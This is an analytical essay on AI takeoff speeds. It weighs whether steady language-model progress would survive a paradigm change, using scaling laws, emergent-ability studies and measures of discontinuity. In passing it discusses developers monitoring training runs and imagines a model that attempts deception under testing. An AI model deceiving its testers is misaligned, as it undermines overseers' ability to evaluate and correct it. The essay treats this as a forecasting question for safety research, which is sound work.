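# Whether the smooth progress of language models would continue through a change of AI paradigm

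## The argument from smooth progress and the reply to it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability, or from a modest effect on the economy, to far beyond it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how long this period would last. Hanson expected takeoff to take decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take somewhere between a few hours and a few years, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.

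Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved steadily enough since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 that many observers count their record as evidence against a sudden takeoff of any kind of AI. Others reply that the record shows how AI progresses under one way of training, and that progress under another might be quite different.

Developers have based safety plans on the view that progress will be steady. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can, to arrive at a single discontinuous moment, and that it initially withheld GPT-2 for this reason. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.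 Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar assumption, which it calls "approximate continuity". If the assumption holds, a developer can extrapolate what the next models will be able to do and prepare tests and safeguards in advance, but safeguards designed for a modest advance could be inadequate if capabilities jump instead.

### How a language model learns

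A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of adjustable numbers. Pretraining sets those numbers by having the network predict text. The training program takes a passage from a huge store of human writing and hides what follows, and the network gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The program then calculates the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the fragment that did come next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of fragments.

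A language model learns grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a sense of how people carry an argument from one sentence to the next without being taught each one, because predicting human writing well requires them. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do basic sums, and GPT-4 and its contemporaries added basic competence at coding, mathematics and reading images.

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed text with the system's own attempts. A scoring rule rewards the outcome of each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned chess, Go and Atari games this way, with no human games to copy. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to a language model after pretraining. For example, the model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the choices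 that led to correct ones more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has had a lot of this further training, so that it works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is the best-known early example.

In pretraining, the data always contains the right continuation, so the model gets a correction from every fragment of text. In reinforcement learning, the system learns only when some of its attempts turn out better than others, which may never happen if the task is too hard. But reinforcement learning isn't limited to what people have already written down.

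### Three depths of "paradigm"

A paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic way of learning. How large the family is depends on what a writer counts as basic, and writers use the word at three depths:

- Deep learning, meaning networks of many layers that adjust their numbers to reduce a measured error. MuZero and GPT-4 both belong to it. A change at this depth would mean AI that learns on some other principle.
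- The transformer language model, meaning one particular network design, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, put to work on predicting text. GPT-4 belongs to this family and MuZero does not. A change here would mean that the leading systems no longer had a text predictor at their centre.
- The training method applied to such a model, for instance pretraining with only light adjustment afterwards, or pretraining followed by a great deal of reinforcement learning.

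People who seem to disagree about paradigms are often using the word in different senses. OpenAI calls models that reason in written steps a "new paradigm", which is a change of training method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses "paradigm shift" for something larger, so that even radically different training techniques can still belong to the existing paradigm. Whether smooth progress has already survived a change of paradigm therefore depends on the definition. It has been tested once in OpenAI's sense, with reasoning models, but the record since GPT-2 includes no test if the paradigm is deep learning itself.

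### Takeoff, and Christiano's test for a slow one

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group, lists these ranges and adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. The dispute over language models concerns a slightly looser sense of "fast", in which takeoff lasts days to months and comes before weaker AI has visibly transformed the world.

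Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more exact test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Any four years that include a one-year doubling also include a doubling overall, as long as the economy doesn't shrink in the other three, so the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts. Christiano expected takeoff to be slow in this sense, and also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano therefore expected several years of growth far faster than any in history before growth became explosive.

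Christiano published the test a year before GPT-2 appeared, so the case for gradual takeoff did not begin as an inference from language models and would still have support if that inference failed. He argued more broadly that if people can build something very powerful now, they could probably have built a somewhat weaker version a little earlier, and that the weaker version would already have changed the world a good deal.

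### The premises, and where the reply attacks them

Stripped down, the argument from smooth progress runs as follows.

1. Progress since GPT-2 has been smooth.
2. What made it smooth is general to AI.
3. Later paradigms will share that cause.
4. So a sudden takeoff is unlikely.

Both camps can accept premise 1, provided "progress" means general ability and not the score on any one task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Ruan and colleagues, who found that three dimensions account for most of the variation in language models' scores on eight standard benchmarks. The main dimension rises smoothly over a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Scores on single tasks rise less smoothly, though the paper found only a few examples of a model going from chance level to above 90% in one step of scaling.

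Premise 2 needs a cause of smooth progress that isn't specific to text, and its defenders offer several. One is computing power, since a recent essay from OpenAI attributes progress in machine intelligence, at a high level, to increasing computational power, and companies have to buy chips and build data centres gradually. Another is Christiano's point that weaker versions come earlier, which applies to any technology.

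The DeepMind paper adds an argument from the division of labour. When thousands of researchers work on one goal, their effort splits into many streams. A breakthrough in one stream leaves the others as bottlenecks if the streams depend on each other. If they can substitute for each other, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, which is steadier than any one of them. (The total of a hundred equal and fully independent streams would fluctuate a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a single stream.) Researchers also tend to find the easy insights first, which leaves fewer large ones to find. The mechanism is plausible, but it assumes that many people are already working on the right subproblems.

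That assumption is the weak point of premise 3. The paper concedes that a sufficiently large paradigm shift could create "an entirely new set of subproblems and a qualitatively different rate of progress". Even a new training technique within the present paradigm would probably follow its own scaling law (a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute), which might start well above the old one. The authors think this unlikely but don't rule it out. They rely on the claim that "business-as-usual scaling" will not produce a large jump, which is much weaker than the claim that no kind of AI will.

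People who make this reply accept premise 1 but reject either premise 2 or premise 3. Those who reject premise 2 attribute the smooth progress to pretraining itself. In their view, each increase in text and computing power made the models slightly better at imitating people, and other learning methods need not improve as steadily. Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like learning method to overtake language models, gives the most developed version of this argument.

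Someone who denies premise 3 can agree that the cause of smooth progress has been general up to now. Suppose progress has been smooth because developers could afford only a little more computing power each year. If the next method needs far less computing power than the data centres of the day already supply, that limit will no longer apply, and the method's first serious training run could use a thousand times what it requires. Defenders of premise 3 answer that the new method will also have poor early versions, and that people will notice and use them. The disagreement then depends largely on how long the method would be useful but unremarkable. Another year of steady gains from language models does little to settle that, since it mainly supports premise 1, which neither side disputes.

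### Performance, design and speed

The word "continuous" is confusing here because people use it for three different things, none of which guarantees either of the others. Continuity of performance means that some measure of ability rises without a discontinuity, which is a sudden rise well above the earlier trend. Continuity of design means that each new system is a modest modification of an older one. Speed is how much changes per month or year.

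Designs can change greatly while performance rises steadily. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of British economic output, which followed a smooth exponential curve over the centuries in which steam engines and factories displaced hand labour, with no visible break at the Industrial Revolution. One likely reason is that a new method usually starts out worse than the mature one it will replace. Its backers improve it on a small scale, and most users switch only once it performs as well as the old one, so the best available performance may change its rate of growth but does not jump. National output also combines many industries, so it would hide a jump in any one of them.

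Yudkowsky, who debated takeoff with Christiano in 2021, objects that such curves are easy to find afterwards but hard to pick out beforehand. The same essay illustrates his point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about improvement on a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms all of society. A historian who had the right measure would later see the same rate of growth in both years.

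Steady progress can also be extremely fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Setting human output at 1 and holding it there, the arithmetic goes like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
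|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

AI output stays on its trend throughout. Total output almost doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. Yet people living through it would see growth rise from 2% to 100% a year in four years. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, its curve would be just as smooth, but the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only a third of human output. Total output would have grown by only about a third in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would not count as slow. Some forecasts are roughly of this kind. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson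 expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* claims only that progress will be smooth relative to the inputs to AI development (computing power, research effort and data), and explicitly not relative to calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could increase sharply, and ability could jump from one month to the next while staying on trend relative to that effort. Premises 1 to 3 could therefore all be true and a fast takeoff could still follow. To rule one out, the argument also needs a reason to think that the inputs will keep growing at a manageable pace.

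People disagree about how much comfort continuity gives when progress is too fast to manage. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay that distinguishes discontinuous jumps from fast but continuous progress, argues that continuous progress always produces systems of intermediate ability. For example, a developer who regularly tests a model for deception should see one that attempts it badly before seeing one that does it well. A commenter on the essay imagined a new reinforcement learning algorithm whose first training run reaches a preschooler's level after 24 hours and superintelligence after 48. This would be continuous by the essay's definition, but the commenter saw no practical benefit in that. The essay's author replied that the developer could still stop the run at around human level, given close enough monitoring and some prior reason to be afraid.

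## What counts as a discontinuity and how it is measured

Progress on a measure can be discontinuous in several ways. A level jump is a one-off step up, after which progress continues at the old rate. Its size in years is how long the same gain would have taken at the old rate. A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can happen without any unusually large step. A rise from zero happens when a system is the first to score above zero on a measure, which makes it look infinitely better than every earlier system.

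A level jump matters for takeoff if it is large, shows up on a broad measure of ability and ends near or above the human level, because people then never get to work with the systems in between. A change of slope can matter more in the long run. If progress becomes three times as fast, it is ten years ahead of the old trend after five years and twenty years ahead after ten, while a ten-year level jump stays ten years ahead. A change of slope usually gives more warning, though, unless the new slope is extremely steep.

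Most rises from zero are harmless, since nearly every new product goes from useless to slightly useful. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, gives the example of Google's search engine in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, where quality rose very steeply between not working and working a little. A rise from zero would matter if it carried a new system past everything older systems could do before anyone had time to respond, and Soares expects this to happen with some AI systems.

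### Years of progress at the old rate

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives one way to measure the size of a level jump. It describes a study of the history of technology carried out mostly between 2015 and 2019. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a measure. A cotton gin takes the seeds out of cotton, and a historian could compare gins by the cotton they clean per minute, the cotton they clean per worker per day or the injuries they cause. A new gin might be a leap on one of these and ordinary on the others. AI Impacts leaves out measures that someone has constructed to contain a jump, and measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.
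2. Fit the earlier trend. The researchers record the best value known at each date and assume that growth is either linear or exponential unless the data clearly show otherwise. The rate is the average between the first and last points of the stretch they choose.
3. Convert the new point into years. Divide the latest gain by the old yearly rate, then subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose the record stands at 600 units, progress has run at two units a year, and five years later a new record reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.
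4. Apply the thresholds. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

Because of the subtraction, when a field stands still for a century and then catches up all at once, the jump does not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts also excludes any point with fewer than two earlier points, because it has no trend to depart from. This rule excludes most rises from zero. The researchers searched specifically for jumps, starting from about ninety suggestions, so large jumps are probably more common in their cases than in technology generally.

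The choices in the second step can decide the result. Suppose the best machine of some kind makes 10 parts an hour in 2000, 14 in 2008, 20 in 2016, 28 in 2018 and 40 in 2020, and a new design makes 200 in 2022. A straight line from 2000 to 2020 rises by 1.5 parts an hour each year. The new design adds 160 parts an hour, which is about 107 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves a jump of about 105 years.

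The same numbers can be plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and steady percentage growth is a straight line. Output quadrupled between 2000 and 2020, which is one doubling every ten years. The new design multiplies output by five, or 2.3 doublings, which is 23 years of progress at that rate and a jump of 21 years. If the trend starts in 2016 instead, output has been doubling every four years, so the same 2.3 doublings equal about nine years of progress and the jump is only seven years.

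| Stretch used for the earlier trend | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2020 | 105 years (large) | 21 years (substantial) |
| 2016 to 2020 | 30 years (substantial) | 7 years (below both thresholds) |

AI Impacts would probably settle on seven years. Its researchers lean towards exponential curves in doubtful cases, and they start a new trend after two fast points in a row.

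The example also shows that the method can miss a change in the rate of progress. Output doubled every 16 years until 2016 and every four years after that, so growth became four times as fast. Yet on a logarithmic axis the machines of 2018 and 2020 count as jumps of only about six and four years, and a search for discontinuities would find none in the series.

### Jumps in training and jumps between systems

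A jump in AI performance can occur during a single system's training or between one system and the next. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reproduces a reply from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who says that she usually means one system doing much better than a previous one. She doesn't see why a jump during training would be important unless it makes the finished system discontinuously better than its predecessor, and in that case she would rather talk about the difference between the two systems.

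Jumps seem to happen within a training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in a small model's word lengths, vocabulary and other continuous measures, all at the same point in training. But a model can go through such a change and still end training about where the trend predicted.

A system can also learn smoothly during training and still be far ahead of its predecessor. Soares points out that nobody claims AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, had massive discontinuities in its learning curve. But DeepMind had rebuilt the design rather than just training the earlier AlphaGo a little more, and the new system learned along a much steeper curve. The imagined two-day training run to superintelligence is an extreme case, since anyone comparing finished systems would see an enormous jump.

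Grace's comparison is therefore more useful for takeoff, because laws, safeguards and expectations are based on the systems people already have. The shape of the curve within a run still matters to a developer who hopes to stop it in time. Soares thinks the central disagreement is whether the main improvement will come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems arriving on steeper ones. That is close to asking whether a paradigm change would break the trend.

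### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

The pretraining loss of language models falls smoothly as they get larger, but their scores on particular tasks often don't rise smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) scored sharply above chance. Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. The paper plots scores against training compute rather than dates, but developers add compute year by year, so a jump at some level of compute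 can also be a sudden, unexpected jump over time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule produces most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has *L* digits and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p* to the power *L*, while the expected number of wrong digits is *L*(1 − *p*). If *p* rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for a five-digit answer, the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The share of answers that are entirely right rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a small test the first model would probably score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in later models. Schaeffer and his colleagues concede that the digits are not really independent, but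 the formula roughly matches the published curves.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by how many edits each needed to be correct, and found steady improvement instead of jumps. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the strict rule. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

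Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They found that loss on six of the tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require getting every part of a long answer right.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question the smoother score. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 is one edit away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. They add that some of the smooth curves in the 2023 paper use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look small.

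Some breaks remain under better scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pretraining loss. On four of twelve tests, including the exam questions of MMLU and the school mathematics of GSM8K, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, the threshold remained when the researchers scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance climbed gradually past the threshold, so the break was a change of slope rather than a jump in level.

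Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that sudden leaps in ability can come from random variation between training runs. They trained hundreds of small models at each of several sizes to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the data. They then tested the models on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous score. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. A chart with one run per size, which is usually all that developers can afford, shows a leap when one model is in the failing group and the next larger one is in the successful group. The larger model really is much better at the task, but the chance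 of getting a successful model was changing slowly. The split into two groups did appear abruptly, once the models were big enough to learn the skill at all.

Continuous scores aren't always predictable either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied twelve multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On one set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of the questions. This fell to 40% when they measured that probability relative to the wrong options, because the wrong options' probabilities fluctuate as models grow. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On some of the others,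 performance was noisy or got worse with scale, and on some it improved suddenly.

Researchers can sometimes predict a sudden gain in ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that they can give smaller models extra training on a task and use the results to predict where the ability will emerge, for models trained with up to four times the compute. This helps in planning the next model, but it wouldn't help much with one trained with a hundred times the compute.

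All of this concerns single tasks, so general ability can still rise smoothly while many of its components don't. All-or-nothing scoring does sometimes reflect the consequences of failure. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a cyberattack that fails at the last step may achieve nothing. In such cases, gradual improvement in the underlying ability can have a sudden effect.

### The missing unit

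General capability has no unit comparable to parts per hour, which seems to undermine any claim that it rose smoothly or jumped. A model that goes from 40% to 60% on a test has improved, but nobody can say whether it improved by as much as one that goes from 60% to 80%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, statistically combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. It relies on an assumed curve that links ability to test scores, and another curve would space the models differently. Time horizons measure the tasks a model can complete by how many minutes they take skilled humans, but that doesn't settle whether going from one hour to two is as big a gain as going from two to four, or only half as big. Converting gains to years of progress doesn't remove the difficulty, since the same machine came out at 105 years or seven.

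The best reply is to ask questions that don't need a unit. Rescaling the axis can't change which system was better or when it appeared. One can ask how many months separated the first AI that could do a fifth of human jobs from the first that could do all of them, which is closer to what people want to know about takeoff. One can also count only jumps that appear on every reasonable scale. If the new machine had made 4,000 parts an hour instead of 200, even the calculation least favourable to a jump would have given about 25 years. The objection does defeat precise claims, such as that one model was twice as big an advance as another, but a large enough jump would be visible on almost any sensible scale.

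### Smoothness found in hindsight

Yudkowsky's objection to smooth curves found after the fact is reasonable, because there are many possible measures and several ways to plot each one. His example is the Wright Flyer, which now fits into a grand story about flight and industry that would have been little help in predicting it at the time. Even if an AI system took over the world in a week, someone could presumably find a measure afterwards that had been rising exponentially all along.

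Someone who tries enough measures of progress will find one that rises smoothly and another that jumps, so either pattern is weak evidence if the measure was chosen after the fact. The remedy is to name the measure beforehand, as researchers did with language models. They fitted scaling laws to small models and used them to predict the loss of larger ones, and OpenAI reported that methods it developed for GPT-4 behaved very predictably across scales.

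But pretraining loss is a poor predictor of what a model will be able to do, as Lourie and colleagues found, so Yudkowsky can accept the curve and still doubt that it is much evidence about impact. The measure also doesn't apply to every new paradigm. MuZero doesn't predict text and has no pretraining loss, so its arrival could neither continue that trend nor break it. To test whether progress stays smooth through a change of paradigm, people need a measure that applies to both the old and the new systems, chosen before the new ones arrive. World output, which Christiano chose in 2018, meets both conditions, but it responds only once AI is already transforming the economy. Tests of useful work respond much earlier, but they bring back the problem of the missing unit.

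## Why pretraining produced steady gains

Pretraining loss is the smoothest part of the language-model record, and a short formula describes it well. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and compared their losses. When a developer divides computing power sensibly between a larger network and more training, the loss *L* depends on the training compute *C* as

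*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *C*₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.) Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so each tenfold increase removes about 11% of the loss that remains. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop-day, 2.37 at ten, 2.11 at a hundred and 1.88 at a thousand. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

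The loss can't fall like this forever, because even a perfect predictor could not always guess what a person will write next. In 2022 a team at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it with these constants:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

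Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of text fragments in training. An ideal predictor would have a loss of 1.69. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) attributes the other two terms to the limited size of the network and amount of training. With the best balance between *N* and *D*, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69. Total loss falls from 2.33 at 10^21 calculations to 2.14 at 10^22, 2.00 at 10^23 and 1.91 at 10^24, so each tenfold increase reduces it by less than the one before.

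Scaling laws summarise experiments, and nobody has proved that they must hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the slope can differ between training set-ups, and treats a scaling law as a fit to a limited range of conditions.

Scaling laws relate loss to compute, not to time. Loss fell steadily each year because developers increased compute at a steady pace. On the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, compute for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year. With Kaplan's exponent, that growth lowers loss by about 7% a year. An explanation of smooth progress therefore has to cover both why loss falls smoothly with compute and why compute grew steadily.

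Only one of the four likely causes, the imitation of human text, is specific to pretraining. This mostly supports premise 2, that the cause of smooth progress is general to AI. But any of the other three might not apply to a particular new method.

| Cause | Where it applies | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over many small skills | Deep learning on a broad mix of tasks | If most abilities depend on one or two advances |
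| Imitation of human text | Pretraining, and methods that start from a pretrained model | If the new method starts from nothing |
| Compute bought in affordable steps | Any technology with expensive inputs | If the new method needs much less compute than developers already own |
| A stream of better algorithms and data | Any well-funded technology, though better text helps only methods that learn from it | If one improvement is far larger than the rest |

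### An average over many small skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that predicting text takes an enormous number of separate facts and skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently useful ones first. Usefulness falls off as a power law, so the *k*th skill matters for a share of the text proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A network that has learned the first *n* skills still does badly on text that needs a later one, and the total share of such text is proportional to *n*^−α. If twice as many parameters can hold twice as many skills, the loss above the floor is a power law in the number of parameters, even though the network learns each skill all at once.

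"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested the idea that smooth progress can come from many abrupt gains, using an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether three particular positions in a string of 100 ones and zeros contain an odd number of ones. The most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples, while the hundredth makes up one in 1,800. The networks made no progress on a given subtask for a while and then learned it quickly. Their average loss still followed a smooth power law, because learning one more rare subtask hardly changes the average.

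The pattern is less tidy in real language models. Michaud and his colleagues tracked the loss on individual text fragments across models ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some fragments the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on several skills, but that assumption also makes the theory harder to refute. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found some support for the theory within training runs. They divided the total loss among groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs in the groups that were invisible in the total.

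A smooth fall in the loss did not guarantee smooth improvement on particular tasks, even apart from the effects of all-or-nothing scoring. Scores that combine many tasks improve more steadily than scores on single tasks, for the same reason that the loss does.

Averaging isn't specific to language models, since the networks in the artificial task had never seen any text. But it requires many skills that a system learns at different times. If nearly all of a future system's abilities depended on one learning mechanism, they might appear together once its designers got that mechanism right. Averaging smooths the progress of a single method as it scales up, but it doesn't limit how far one method can be ahead of another.

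### Imitation and early partial competence

A network that has learned only which words are common already predicts text better than chance. A better one also learns grammar, and still better ones learn facts and some reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues describe language tasks as having a "high ceiling and low floor", which let them follow trends over more than seven orders of magnitude in scale. The gains were also general, with loss on Wikipedia, books and other text outside the training data falling in parallel with loss on text like the training data.

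Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that language models get their impressive abilities almost entirely by imitating their training text. If he is right, a language model can copy partial competence from people, which a system trained from scratch by reinforcement learning has to discover for itself. Even a model that imitates programmers badly sometimes produces useful code, so people notice and use the weak versions.

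Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning started to work on language models partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. The benefits of imitation can therefore survive a change of training method if the new training begins with a pretrained model, but a paradigm not built around a text predictor would lose them.

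The artificial task suggests that a smooth loss curve probably doesn't require imitation. Imitation matters more for usefulness, because it makes early systems worth using long before they are reliable. This is the best argument for expecting a new paradigm to break the trend.

### Compute that firms could afford

The third cause is that money limited how much compute any one company could add. Training compute that grows 4.1-fold a year grows about 1.3-million-fold in ten years. On a logarithmic axis, a developer would have to add those ten years of growth at once, on top of the year's normal growth, to produce what AI Impacts calls a substantial jump in the loss. Even a thousandfold increase in one year would put the loss less than four years ahead of its trend. No company could have bought a million times more computing power than its rivals, so extra spending alone was unlikely to cause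 a substantial jump.

The same constraint applies to any technology whose performance depends on expensive equipment, which makes it the most general of the four causes.

But compute can't be the whole explanation for recent progress. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025, which added to doubts about whether larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile. Anson Ho observes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

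### From LSTMs to transformers

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If it needs three times as much, the improvement counts as a threefold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or twice as efficient every eight months, which can look like the result of a steady stream of inventions.

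The largest change was the move from LSTMs to transformers around 2017. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one fragment at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can look back at every earlier fragment directly. Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on fragments near the start of a passage but worse on later ones.

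Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gap between transformers and LSTMs changes with scale, using models with up to about 29 million parameters. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the transformer's loss above the irreducible minimum by about 19%, but the LSTM's by only about 14%. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the transformer at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much at a lower loss. Extrapolating the curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives the transformer an efficiency gain of about 77 times.

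The transformer brought both a jump in level and a change of slope. The jump was a 77-fold gain, which equals about three years of growth in compute at 4.1 times a year. This is well short of the ten-year threshold, so the best-known change of network design in the record was too small to count as a substantial discontinuity in the loss.

A second improvement came from correcting a mistake. Developers following Kaplan's results had made their networks too large and trained them on too little text, which the Chinchilla paper corrected in 2022. Gundlach and his colleagues estimate that the gain was 3.7 times by 2023 and that it also rose with compute. Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

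Most of the other changes the researchers tested on small models, such as newer activation functions, position encodings and optimisers, gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes from the LSTM to a modern transformer, including the change of architecture, together gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

One paper calculates that algorithmic progress had produced a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, with the transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. It concludes that this progress was "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

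### How one step can look like a stream

Byrnes uses an example to show how estimates of algorithmic progress can climb steadily even if progress came in a few large steps. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the usual method records a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the extra gain comes entirely from using the 2018 invention at larger scale.

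The apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which each text fragment passes through only part of the network. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers trained with the same compute stays at a factor of two.

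That factor of two may grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate the gain from mixture of experts at 7 and 20 times with more compute, which would make it another large step.

Much of the apparently steady gain in pretraining efficiency therefore probably came from a few large improvements whose benefits grew over the years as compute increased. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though. Gundlach and his colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to training runs roughly a hundred thousand times larger. Changing the difference between the slopes of their two curves by a quarter gives a total efficiency gain of between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. A less favourable way of making the same adjustment gives a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. They also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better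 tuning might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

The older view that progress was steady also has weak support. Ho acknowledges in his Epoch AI essay that his own model assumed progress was exponential and depended only on time, so its estimates can't show that progress was steady. Estimates of the yearly gain in the studies he collected range from about 1.1 to 300 times. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

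### What nanochat suggests about the smaller gains

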